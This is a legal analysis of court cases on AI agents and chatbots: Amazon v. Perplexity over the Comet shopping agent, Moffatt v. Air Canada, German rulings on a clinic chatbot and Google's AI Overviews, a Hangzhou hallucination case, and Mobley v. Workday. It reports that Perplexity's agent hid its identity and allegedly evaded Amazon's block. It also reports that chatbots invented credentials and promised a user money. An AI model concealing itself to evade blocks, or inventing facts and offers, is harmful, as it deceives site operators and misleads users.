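Suppose a user logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy batteries. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction for the next step, such as opening one of the search results. The user's browser then requests that page from Amazon, as it would if the user had clicked the link. The Assistant repeats this process until it has placed the order. Perplexity says that the user's login details stay on the user's device and never reach its servers (quoted in Digital Commerce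 360, 2025).

Every request the agent makes reaches Amazon from the customer's computer, but Perplexity decides what to request. The vendor of a scripted shopping tool could instead write the steps once, sell the program and have no involvement in any particular purchase.

### From warnings to an injunction

A browser normally sends each website a short line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the Assistant, which made it hard for Amazon to tell the agent from a human shopper and block it.

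Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that bypassed it. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon first blocked it.

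Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter of October 31, told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Chrome and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store. Amazon sued on November 4 under the CFAA and a similar California statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Amazon wrote that Perplexity's trespass was "no less unlawful" for involving "code rather than a lockpick," as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

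Perplexity publicly replied that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor" and compared the Assistant to an employee, Customer Experience Dive reported. In court, it said almost the opposite, that the Assistant was "mere computer software" with no intent beyond what the user directs. The second description suited its defense better, because a human personal shopper can break the law. A shopper who was banned by Amazon but kept using clients' accounts would be in much the same position as Power Ventures.

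The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, thought the case was close, but on March 9, 2026, she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a court decides the whole case. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The order banned Perplexity's agents from those accounts and told the company to destroy the data it had obtained through them (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The Ninth Circuit suspended the order about a week later while Perplexity appealed, so it never took full effect.

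### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, that it did so without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, and that it obtained information as a result. Amazon also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The appeal depended almost entirely on the meaning of "accessed".

Perplexity said that its computers had never accessed Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at the checkout without Apple itself accessing the shop's website. Amazon answered that Safari displays pages, whereas the Assistant makes choices. It argued that the agent's actions were Perplexity's, since the instructions came from Perplexity's servers and Perplexity had itself said that the agent "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

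At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was not really built with AI in mind and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On August 4, 2026, the three judges unanimously lifted the injunction. They found no earlier case that settled the matter. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused on whether Power had permission. Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), where a browser extension passively copied data that Facebook had already sent to its users, but the judges thought the Assistant did more than that.

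The judges therefore returned to the statute's text, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The word covers individuals and companies, and the court held that the Assistant is neither. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool," Smith wrote. The judges then asked whether Perplexity had used this tool to access Amazon. They took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or database. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never communicated with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, entered Amazon's system, with the Assistant's help.

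For the technical facts, the court drew on a brief supporting Perplexity. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection*, McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) explained on behalf of several digital-rights and technology groups that only the browser communicates with a website's server, and that the Assistant analyses pages the browser has already displayed.

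The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in private CFAA suits because the same words define crimes. If Perplexity's access to Amazon violated the CFAA, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the court doubted that Congress meant to make it a crime to shop with an AI browser.

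The court rejected the California claim for the same reason. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but customers had decided to use it anyway. Amazon's expert gave only one example of a security risk involving a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's.

### Was the user really the visitor?

The word "whoever" rules out the Assistant as the one who accessed Amazon, but it can't settle whether the user or Perplexity did, because both are persons under the statute. The difference between them was that the user's computer, not Perplexity's, contacted Amazon.

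That test is incomplete too. A hacker who breaks into a bank's servers through a stranger's laptop also reaches them only through that laptop, yet nobody would say that the stranger had accessed the bank. Comet's users, by contrast, asked for the visit, which suggests that consent and control matter as well as the route the data takes. The court partly accepted this by leaving open whether a company could control its agent "in such a way as to gain entry" to a website's servers.

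Amazon's position is stronger under the California statute, which also applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes" a computer to be accessed. Perplexity's servers chose each step of a purchase, so they arguably helped cause the requests that followed. The court responded briefly that the statute focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, which it said was the user. It did not explain why two parties could not both cause the same visit.

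Under the ruling, the most damaging allegation against Perplexity, that it released an update to defeat Amazon's barrier, also had no effect. If the allegation is true, Perplexity behaved much as Power and Bidder's Edge had when they changed addresses. But such evasion bears on whether a visitor has permission, and the court did not reach that question because it had decided that Perplexity was not the visitor.

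Perplexity's supporters worried more about how a victory for Amazon would affect other software. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, pointed out that journalists and researchers study online platforms with browser extensions and other tools that rely on volunteers' accounts. If a platform could make such a tool illegal under hacking law by sending its maker a letter, it could stop research it disliked. Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, which a shopper's agent has no reason to look at.

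These concerns are good reasons to read a criminal law narrowly, but they do not show that a retailer must admit every agent. Perplexity also argued that the CFAA does not prevent companies from visiting public websites (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That may be right for product pages, which anyone can see, but orders and saved addresses are behind a password, and *hiQ* gives much weaker support for accessing those.

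Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision. He had called the trial judge's order "a shockingly poor effort" to deal with the technology, and he credited the appeal judges with addressing the new feature of the case, software acting on its users' instructions. He also noted that the appeal judges had not overturned *Power Ventures*.

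### Agents that run somewhere else

Many AI agents do not run on the user's computer. The provider may instead run a browser in its own data centre, sign in with the user's details and contact the retailer directly. The Ninth Circuit did not decide how the CFAA applies to that arrangement. Ropes & Gray and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* both advise providers that the arrangement carries more risk, because the provider's own machines would be accessing the website, as Power's did.

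The customer might count as the visitor even then. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a copyright case about Cablevision, a company that recorded television programmes for its customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. By that logic, a shopper who asks for batteries is the visitor wherever the agent runs. But the shopper's instruction is much vaguer than the Cablevision customer's. That customer chose the programme to record, while a shopping agent may choose the product, the seller and every page it opens.

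For the same reason, greater autonomy could change the result. The court described an Assistant that depended on both the user's direction and Perplexity's servers. If the purchasing agent in the solvent example logged into the supplier's internal system on its own, a CFAA claim would face another obstacle besides intent. It would be strange to say that the firm had entered the system, because it never asked the agent to do that. If the provider had not entered it either, the statute would apply to nobody.

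A scripted bot would probably have fared no worse than the Assistant. If Perplexity had sold a program that followed a fixed list of steps on the user's computer, its servers would have had even less to do with Amazon, and it would have been easier to argue that the user was the visitor. A script that Perplexity ran on its own servers would look like the crawler in *eBay*. On this approach, where the program runs matters more than whether it contains an AI model. But the provider of an AI agent usually takes part in each task as it happens, so a court has a reason to hold the provider responsible that would not apply to the seller of a finished script.

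Providers could also respond to the ruling by moving their agents onto customers' computers for legal protection, even if the agents behaved no differently and retailers objected just as much.

### What happens to the user

Treating the agent as a tool makes the visit the user's act, but does not necessarily make the user liable. Comet's users were entitled to open their Amazon accounts, and Amazon objected to how they did it. After *Van Buren*, a person does not commit a CFAA offence merely by breaking a rule about how to use a part of a computer they are allowed to enter, so ordinary Comet users probably do not commit one. That could change if Amazon closed someone's account and told them to stay away, and they sent an agent back in.

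Neither Perplexity nor its users are likely to have to pay Amazon under the CFAA. The ruling attributed the access to the users, who had permission, rather than to Perplexity. Amazon had objected to Perplexity's conduct and had no real complaint against the users.

The judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still use contract law to control access, through its terms of service with users. A customer who agreed not to use an unidentified agent, and then used one, may have breached those terms. But a person who bought some batteries has caused hardly any loss that Amazon could prove, and few retailers want to sue their customers, so closing the account is a more realistic penalty. Goldman sees a danger in relying heavily on such terms, because people would have to check every website's terms before letting their software visit it. He also thinks that a site that clearly says it does not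 want agents has a fair claim to some legal support.

To recover from Perplexity, Amazon would need a claim that does not depend on "access". The court expressly left tort claims open. Amazon could argue that Perplexity accepted and broke Amazon's conditions of use, as hiQ did with LinkedIn's, or that Perplexity knowingly induced customers to break them.

Trespass to chattels, which worked for eBay, looks less promising for Amazon. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that unwanted electronic messages are not a trespass unless they damage a computer system or interfere with how it works. An agent that buys things at roughly the pace of a human shopper puts little strain on Amazon's servers. The trial judge counted the money Amazon spent on blocking Comet as a loss under the CFAA, but that spending would probably not support a trespass claim, because the court in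 *Hamidi* did not treat the effort of blocking messages as harm to the system.

An older case about a scripted bot gives Amazon some support. In 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal grounds against RMG, whose software let ticket brokers quickly buy seats for popular concerts. The facts remain murky, but Goldman understands that the brokers operated the software themselves, while RMG helped them avoid blocks by passing their requests through many internet addresses. On that reading, RMG lost even though its customers ran the tool. Goldman suggests that courts may look at how much a provider helps and treat it as the legally relevant actor above some threshold, which nobody has yet defined. This approach would fit both *RMG* and the Perplexity ruling, but he expects inconsistent results and expensive litigation.

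### Amazon's next moves

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10, 2026, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continued in the trial court because the appeals court had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the two hacking statutes with the evidence it had presented.

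Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta that could shop on Amazon's website. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them.

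An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery app needs the restaurant to cook the meal and can hardly hide that it is placing orders. A shopping agent that looks like an ordinary browser can operate without the retailer's cooperation, so Amazon can enforce its rule only if it can detect the agent.

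On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both the complaint and the block on Muse relied more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how its own servers worked. The appeal judges had limited their decision to the record before them, and the most important finding in that record was that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. If Amazon could disprove that finding, Perplexity would lose its main basis for arguing that only the user had entered the store.

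## What a company's chatbot says: Moffatt v. Air Canada

Perplexity's Assistant placed orders on a website, but most chatbots only answer questions. A wrong answer can still cost a customer money or damage a company's reputation. In the best-known ruling on this, a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger for bad advice from its chatbot. Courts in Germany and China have since ruled on products known to use generative AI, meaning models that compose new text. They have disagreed about how far a company is responsible for that text.

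### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page where Air Canada said it did not consider requests made after the trip.

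Moffatt booked flights both ways at full price and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat, and an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund, so Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

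In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt had not used the term. This tort is an important exception to the rule that negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

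Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found all of this proved. Air Canada owed a duty because Moffatt was its customer, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. An employee had quoted about $380 each way by telephone, and the airline offered no other figure. Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which interest and fees raised to $812.02. (Two of his sums are out by $10, and his own figures really give damages of $670.88.)

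### The airline's defence

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

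The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's paraphrase, and Air Canada's actual argument was even weaker. If an employee had carelessly given Moffatt the same answer, the airline would normally have been vicariously liable. Rivers did not need to rely on vicarious liability because he treated the chatbot's statement as Air Canada's own.

He spent much less time on whether the airline had been careless. He found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he did not identify a particular lapse, such as a missing test. Air Canada had provided no evidence of how it built or checked the chatbot, so the wrong answer was enough to establish carelessness, which in practice comes close to strict liability. An airline that took the case more seriously could have described its testing and submitted the contract terms that Air Canada only mentioned.

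The ruling has limited authority. Courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decisions, and in an unrelated case the Civil Resolution Tribunal described its own earlier decisions as "not binding".

### Scripted or AI?

Air Canada told Rivers nothing about how its chatbot worked, and he did not need to know to decide the case. An Air Canada spokesperson later said that the company had developed it before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* suggests that it may have matched keywords in a question to answers written in advance. If so, it was a scripted bot, not the modern AI many people assumed it was, and someone at the airline or its supplier had written the incorrect answer.

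Sookman (2024) calls *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental step from earlier law, which concerned pre-programmed tools. Attributing a chatbot's statements to the company is easy, since the company's website is its own whatever software runs it. Carelessness is harder to establish, because a language model can give a wrong answer even if every document it draws on is correct, whereas a scripted answer that contradicts the company's own policy page is a mistake someone should have caught.

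Aesthetify is a German clinic for cosmetic treatments whose two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 its AI chatbot falsely told a visitor that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then gave them two more specialist titles that do not exist. According to the clinic, a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own texts, which contained no such claim.

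A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued for an injunction under the law against misleading advertising. The clinic replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided what it answered. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this defence. It relied on an earlier ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about a scripted program that assembled contracts from prewritten blocks of text. Nobody had made a decision about each of those contracts either, but the Federal Court of Justice had treated producing them as the company's own conduct.

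The Hamm judges recognised that an AI chatbot might not use prewritten text, but they saw no legal difference because the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it. After the association complained, the clinic stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist.

The German ruling answers the question that *Moffatt* left open, but only for an injunction, for which the association did not have to prove that the clinic had been careless or that any patient had believed the chatbot. The ruling was not final in June 2026, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026)). Even so, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's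 statements like any other content on a company's website.

### Google's AI summaries

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries shown with its search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes", said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, and connected it to unrelated companies accused of luring customers into subscriptions. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

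The publisher and a related company applied for an injunction. Google relied on a 2018 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, under which a search engine need not check the pages it lists and must act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews. It held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they had their own wording and structure and included claims found on none of the linked pages.

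The court also worried about leaving victims without a remedy. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites over claims that had never appeared on those sites. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, nobody would have to correct a damaging claim that took some research to disprove.

The injunction forbids Google to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said its overviews had already changed. But it had not given the publishers a binding promise with a penalty attached, and the court could not rule out that the same algorithms would produce the statements again.

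Google faced stricter liability for generating the text with AI than it would have with an older automated system. If its search engine had listed a page containing the same accusations, Google could have waited for a complaint about an obvious violation before acting. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood in the case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The theory had some precedent. In 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google might be liable for an incorrect overview but dismissed the case because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

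The Munich judges considered whether a company might have to check an AI-generated statement only after someone complained about it, which would soften the rule, but they did not decide the point. The publishers had complained on February 2, and a search eight days later still produced a similar text. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google planned to appeal.

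A Berlin court took a different view of similar technology four days after the Munich decision. A perfume company had sued a search engine operator because its AI summaries named cheap imitations of the company's perfumes. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the claim, finding that the operator did not steer the content of the summaries and only provided the technical conditions for presenting what other websites said.

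The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts applied different laws. Someone uses a trade mark unlawfully only if they control its use and that use is connected with their own commercial communication. The Berlin summaries also described imitation perfumes that other websites had compared with the originals, whereas the Munich summary contained made-up information. But the courts disagreed about control, and the Munich court stressed that only Google could influence its algorithms. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and fears that treating every AI answer as the company's own statement would encourage companies to block too much.

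### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025, a man in China asked a general-purpose chatbot app about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the app repeated the claim and offered him 100,000 yuan ($14,400, by Sixth Tone's conversion) if the information proved wrong. After he gave it the correct details from the university's website, the app acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed the model and ran the app.

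The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the legal newspaper 浙江法治报, explains why the promise did not bind the company. An AI system has no legal personality, so it can neither make a promise nor act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to express its own intention and had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. Business custom and ordinary expectations also gave the user no good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer of money.

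The app's lack of legal personality cannot by itself explain the result. A purchasing program has none either, yet the rules on automated contracts bind the firm that uses it to place orders. The job the company gave the program matters more. This app answered questions and had no role in settling claims. A company that set up a chatbot to handle refunds would find it much harder to disown a promise to pay one.

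The user also argued that the false information had misled him and cost him a chance to apply. The court first ruled that he had to prove fault. It classified the app as a service, so the strict liability that Chinese law imposes for defective products did not apply. It reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use to test its quality against, and that its provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control its answers. The court also feared that strict liability would hold back the industry.

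The standard of care it set depends on the kind of error. A provider must rigorously screen out illegal content. For ordinary mistakes, it must prominently warn users that answers may be wrong and take the industry's usual measures to improve accuracy. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case in the newspaper, describes the duty on illegal content as a duty to achieve a result, whereas on accuracy the provider only has to make a reasonable effort.

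In the court's view, the company had made that effort by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents before answering, and by displaying warnings in the app. The court would expect more of services in sensitive fields such as healthcare or psychological counselling, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The user also had no evidence that he had missed an application or spent any money because of the error, which seriously weakened his claim.

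Measuring care by industry practice is convenient for judges, but it can be less demanding than the Learned Hand test. A filter that stopped the app from offering users money might be cheap enough for that test to require it, but the company could leave it out and still meet the industry standard if no other provider used one.

### Who was speaking, and about what

The facts account for much of the difference between these results. Air Canada was telling its own customer about its own fares, and nobody was better placed to get them right. The Hangzhou company was answering a question about a university it had no apparent connection to. If Moffatt had asked a general-purpose chatbot the same question, Air Canada would have made no statement, and the chatbot's provider could have defended itself much as the Hangzhou company did. If the university had put the Chinese model on its own admissions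 page, an applicant who missed a deadline because of the model's answer would have had a claim much like Moffatt's.

An operator that has to pay may try to recover the money from the company that supplied the chatbot. In National Magazine, the Canadian lawyer Meghan Bridges says the customer might then try to sue the supplier too. Canadian courts had not decided whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to a consumer who bought nothing from it. Kirsten Thompson, another lawyer quoted there, compares the likely argument between operator and supplier to one between an employer and a staffing agency. The employer complains that the agency sent a bad worker, and the agency says the employer trained the worker badly.

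Google was both provider and operator, so the Munich court did not have to choose between them. Unlike Moffatt and the Chinese user, the publishers were complaining about what other people read about them in the overview. They had not relied on it themselves, and their claim did not require them to. They asked only for an order to stop, which German law grants without proof of fault. For damages, they would generally have had to show that Google was at least negligent.

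Courts still disagree about how much a company can control a generative model. The Hangzhou court treated the provider's limited control as a reason for lighter liability. The Munich court said that Google could have compared the overview with its sources, and the Hamm court pointed to how quickly the clinic had fixed its chatbot. Nobody can check every possible answer from a general-purpose model in advance, but a company can check an answer that someone has complained about, and a clinic can easily test what its chatbot says about its own doctors.

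### Warnings to check the answer

Companies often tell users that AI can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Air Canada similarly argued that Moffatt could have checked the correct policy on a page the chatbot had linked to. Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should have trusted that page more than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. But there was no sign that Air Canada had warned anyone that the chatbot might be wrong, so the case does not settle what effect an explicit warning would have.

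In Hamm, the clinic argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles, but the court granted the association's claim in full. At the Munich hearing, Google said that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a false statement is not lawful just because readers could disprove it with more research. It applied a rule from press law that protects people against false headlines even if the article inside is accurate. The overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that overviews, which Google was promoting as a convenience, would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

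Only the Hangzhou court gave the warnings real weight. The provider had placed them on the welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently on the chat screen. They helped show that the company had taken reasonable care, and they made it less reasonable to believe the offer of money. A general notice would not always be enough under the court's standard, which also requires a direct warning when a user's important interests are at stake.

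A warning mainly affects what its reader can reasonably believe, so it helps against a claim like Moffatt's, especially if it appears next to the answer and tells the customer where to confirm the fare. It helps much less against a claim from someone like the Munich publisher, whose reputation suffers if even some readers ignore the warning. A warning also differs from a contract term that caps what a provider must pay, because the cap binds only the parties who agreed to it.

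Warnings help least when a program acts instead of answering questions. Moffatt could have opened the linked page before paying. In the solvent example, the neighbour whose stock was ruined never saw the purchasing agent's output, so he or she could not have checked it. The firm could have checked the order, so a provider's warning might help the provider blame the firm, but it would not give either of them a defence against the neighbour's claim.

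## When the software vendor is the agent: Mobley v. Workday

Like the neighbour in the solvent example, a job applicant usually doesn't see the output of the software that harms them, and has no contract with the company that made it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American job applicant sued the software's provider, Workday, but not the employers who had rejected him. The federal court in San Francisco has let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The law treats programs as mere instruments, but that doesn't matter here because the supposed agent is a company that can pay damages.

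### A hundred rejections

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes Derek Mobley as a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's tools, and that all of them rejected him although he was qualified. One job, at Hewlett Packard, closely matched work he was already doing there as a contractor. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

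A case against any one employer would have rested on little more than a single rejection, which proves almost nothing. The jobs had Workday in common, and in February 2023 Mobley sued it under federal laws against discrimination at work, chiefly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (which covers race and sex), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

His main claim is for disparate impact. He must identify a specific hiring practice and show that it causes a significant disadvantage for a protected group. He does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, so the claim avoids the difficulty with intent that AI agents create for spoofing law and the CFAA. If a model has learned to mark down long careers, older applicants can challenge the effect even if nobody at Workday wanted it.

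The statutes cover only certain kinds of defendant, though, mainly employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support any theory under which the statutes would cover Workday. Mobley then filed a more detailed complaint.

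### The ruling of July 2024

At this stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a legal claim. Lin's ruling of July 12, 2024, therefore interpreted the statutes but made no findings about what Workday's software does.

She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. The statutes define an agency as someone who regularly "procures" employees for employers or, in some cases, jobs for employees. Mobley had found the vacancies himself and reached Workday's platform only when he applied, and screening people who have already applied does not count as procuring them.

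The agent theory succeeded. All three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Federal appeals courts elsewhere had held that an outside company can itself be liable if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring or firing. Lin agreed, and found that rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions. Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

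Workday cited a Ninth Circuit decision that individual supervisors are not liable as their employer's agents. Lin replied that suing supervisors adds little because they have limited means and work under the employer's close control, neither of which was true of Workday.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who have no idea it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that without agent liability, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that scenario.

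The example supports Mobley's case less than it first appears to, because it concerns intentional discrimination. In the same ruling, Lin dismissed his intentional discrimination claims because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Knowing about a harmful effect is not enough for such a claim. An employer's ignorance is no defence to a disparate-impact claim, so the rejected applicant could still sue the employer. The gap in Mobley's own case is more practical, because only the vendor can change a tool that hundreds of employers use, and only a claim against the vendor combines all the rejections in one case.

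Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from human screeners. She relied on an older case about a company that ran retirement benefits for an employer and used mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Under Workday's argument, that company could have escaped liability by selling the employer software that did the same calculation.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these statutes, had supported Mobley. As *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* explains, it argued that a vendor becomes an agent when an employer gives it significant authority, which an employer may do by relying on the results of a test the vendor runs. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC has since deleted the guidance it had cited, and that in April 2025 President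 Trump told the agency to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement work. That leaves private claimants like Mobley to pursue the theory.

### Rote tools and tools that take part in decisions

Lin accepted Mobley's allegation that Workday's tools were not "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but were "participating in the decision-making process". She did not want to make every software company an employer, however. If an employer sorts its applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is the employer's agent.

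Lin's other examples do not fit a distinction between scripted bots and AI, although the spreadsheet comparison suggests one and Lin mentions that Workday's tools work through "artificial intelligence and machine learning". A filter for historically Black colleges needs only a list of names and one line of code, and the mortality tables were arithmetic. In both examples the outside company was exposed to liability because it had supplied the discriminatory criterion, whereas the spreadsheet user had chosen the age limit alone.

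Lin came closer to this reading in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), where she said that Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet if it screened people only on criteria "specifically selected by the employer alone".

Who chose the criteria matters more than whether the product is a script or an AI agent. Suppose a vendor's staff write 200 fixed scoring rules, one of which deducts points for any career break longer than a year, and an employer switches the product on without reading them. The product is a scripted bot, because the same application always gets the same score, but the employer has let the vendor decide what makes a good candidate. The vendor should therefore count as taking part in the hiring decision. It would have a much better defence if the employer had read the rules and picked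 the career-break rule from a menu. A rule the vendor had switched on by default would fall somewhere between these two cases.

A simple model is harder to classify. Suppose the software scores people on three things that the employer chose, and uses the employer's past hiring to calculate how much weight to give each. The vendor can say that the software merely copies the employer's preferences. An applicant can answer that nobody at the employer chose the weights, and that the employer delegated the task of turning old decisions into a rule for new ones. Workday's lawyers may make an argument like the vendor's, and Lin has left it for a later stage.

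One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, has the same ambiguity. It uses AI to extract skills from a job advertisement and an application, and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The employer in a sense set the criteria by writing the advertisement, but it does not control which skills Workday's tool extracts or how it grades the match. Another such tool could extract different skills from the same advertisement.

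An applicant can rarely tell whether a rejection came from an AI model or a plain script. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, points out that a rejection may simply reflect an employer's "knockout" criteria, such as a minimum qualification. A script could apply those criteria at 1:50 a.m. as easily as an AI model could.

The line also gives vendors a reason to make customers choose more of the settings themselves, whether or not the customers understand them. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, advises employers to be ready to show which AI features they turned on, what criteria they set and why. In any case, hiring an agent does not release employers from liability for their own discrimination.

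### Who can join the case

On May 16, 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people must choose to join. It is open to anyone aged 40 or over who has applied for a job through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and was "denied" an employment recommendation. An applicant was "denied" if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and Workday either passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

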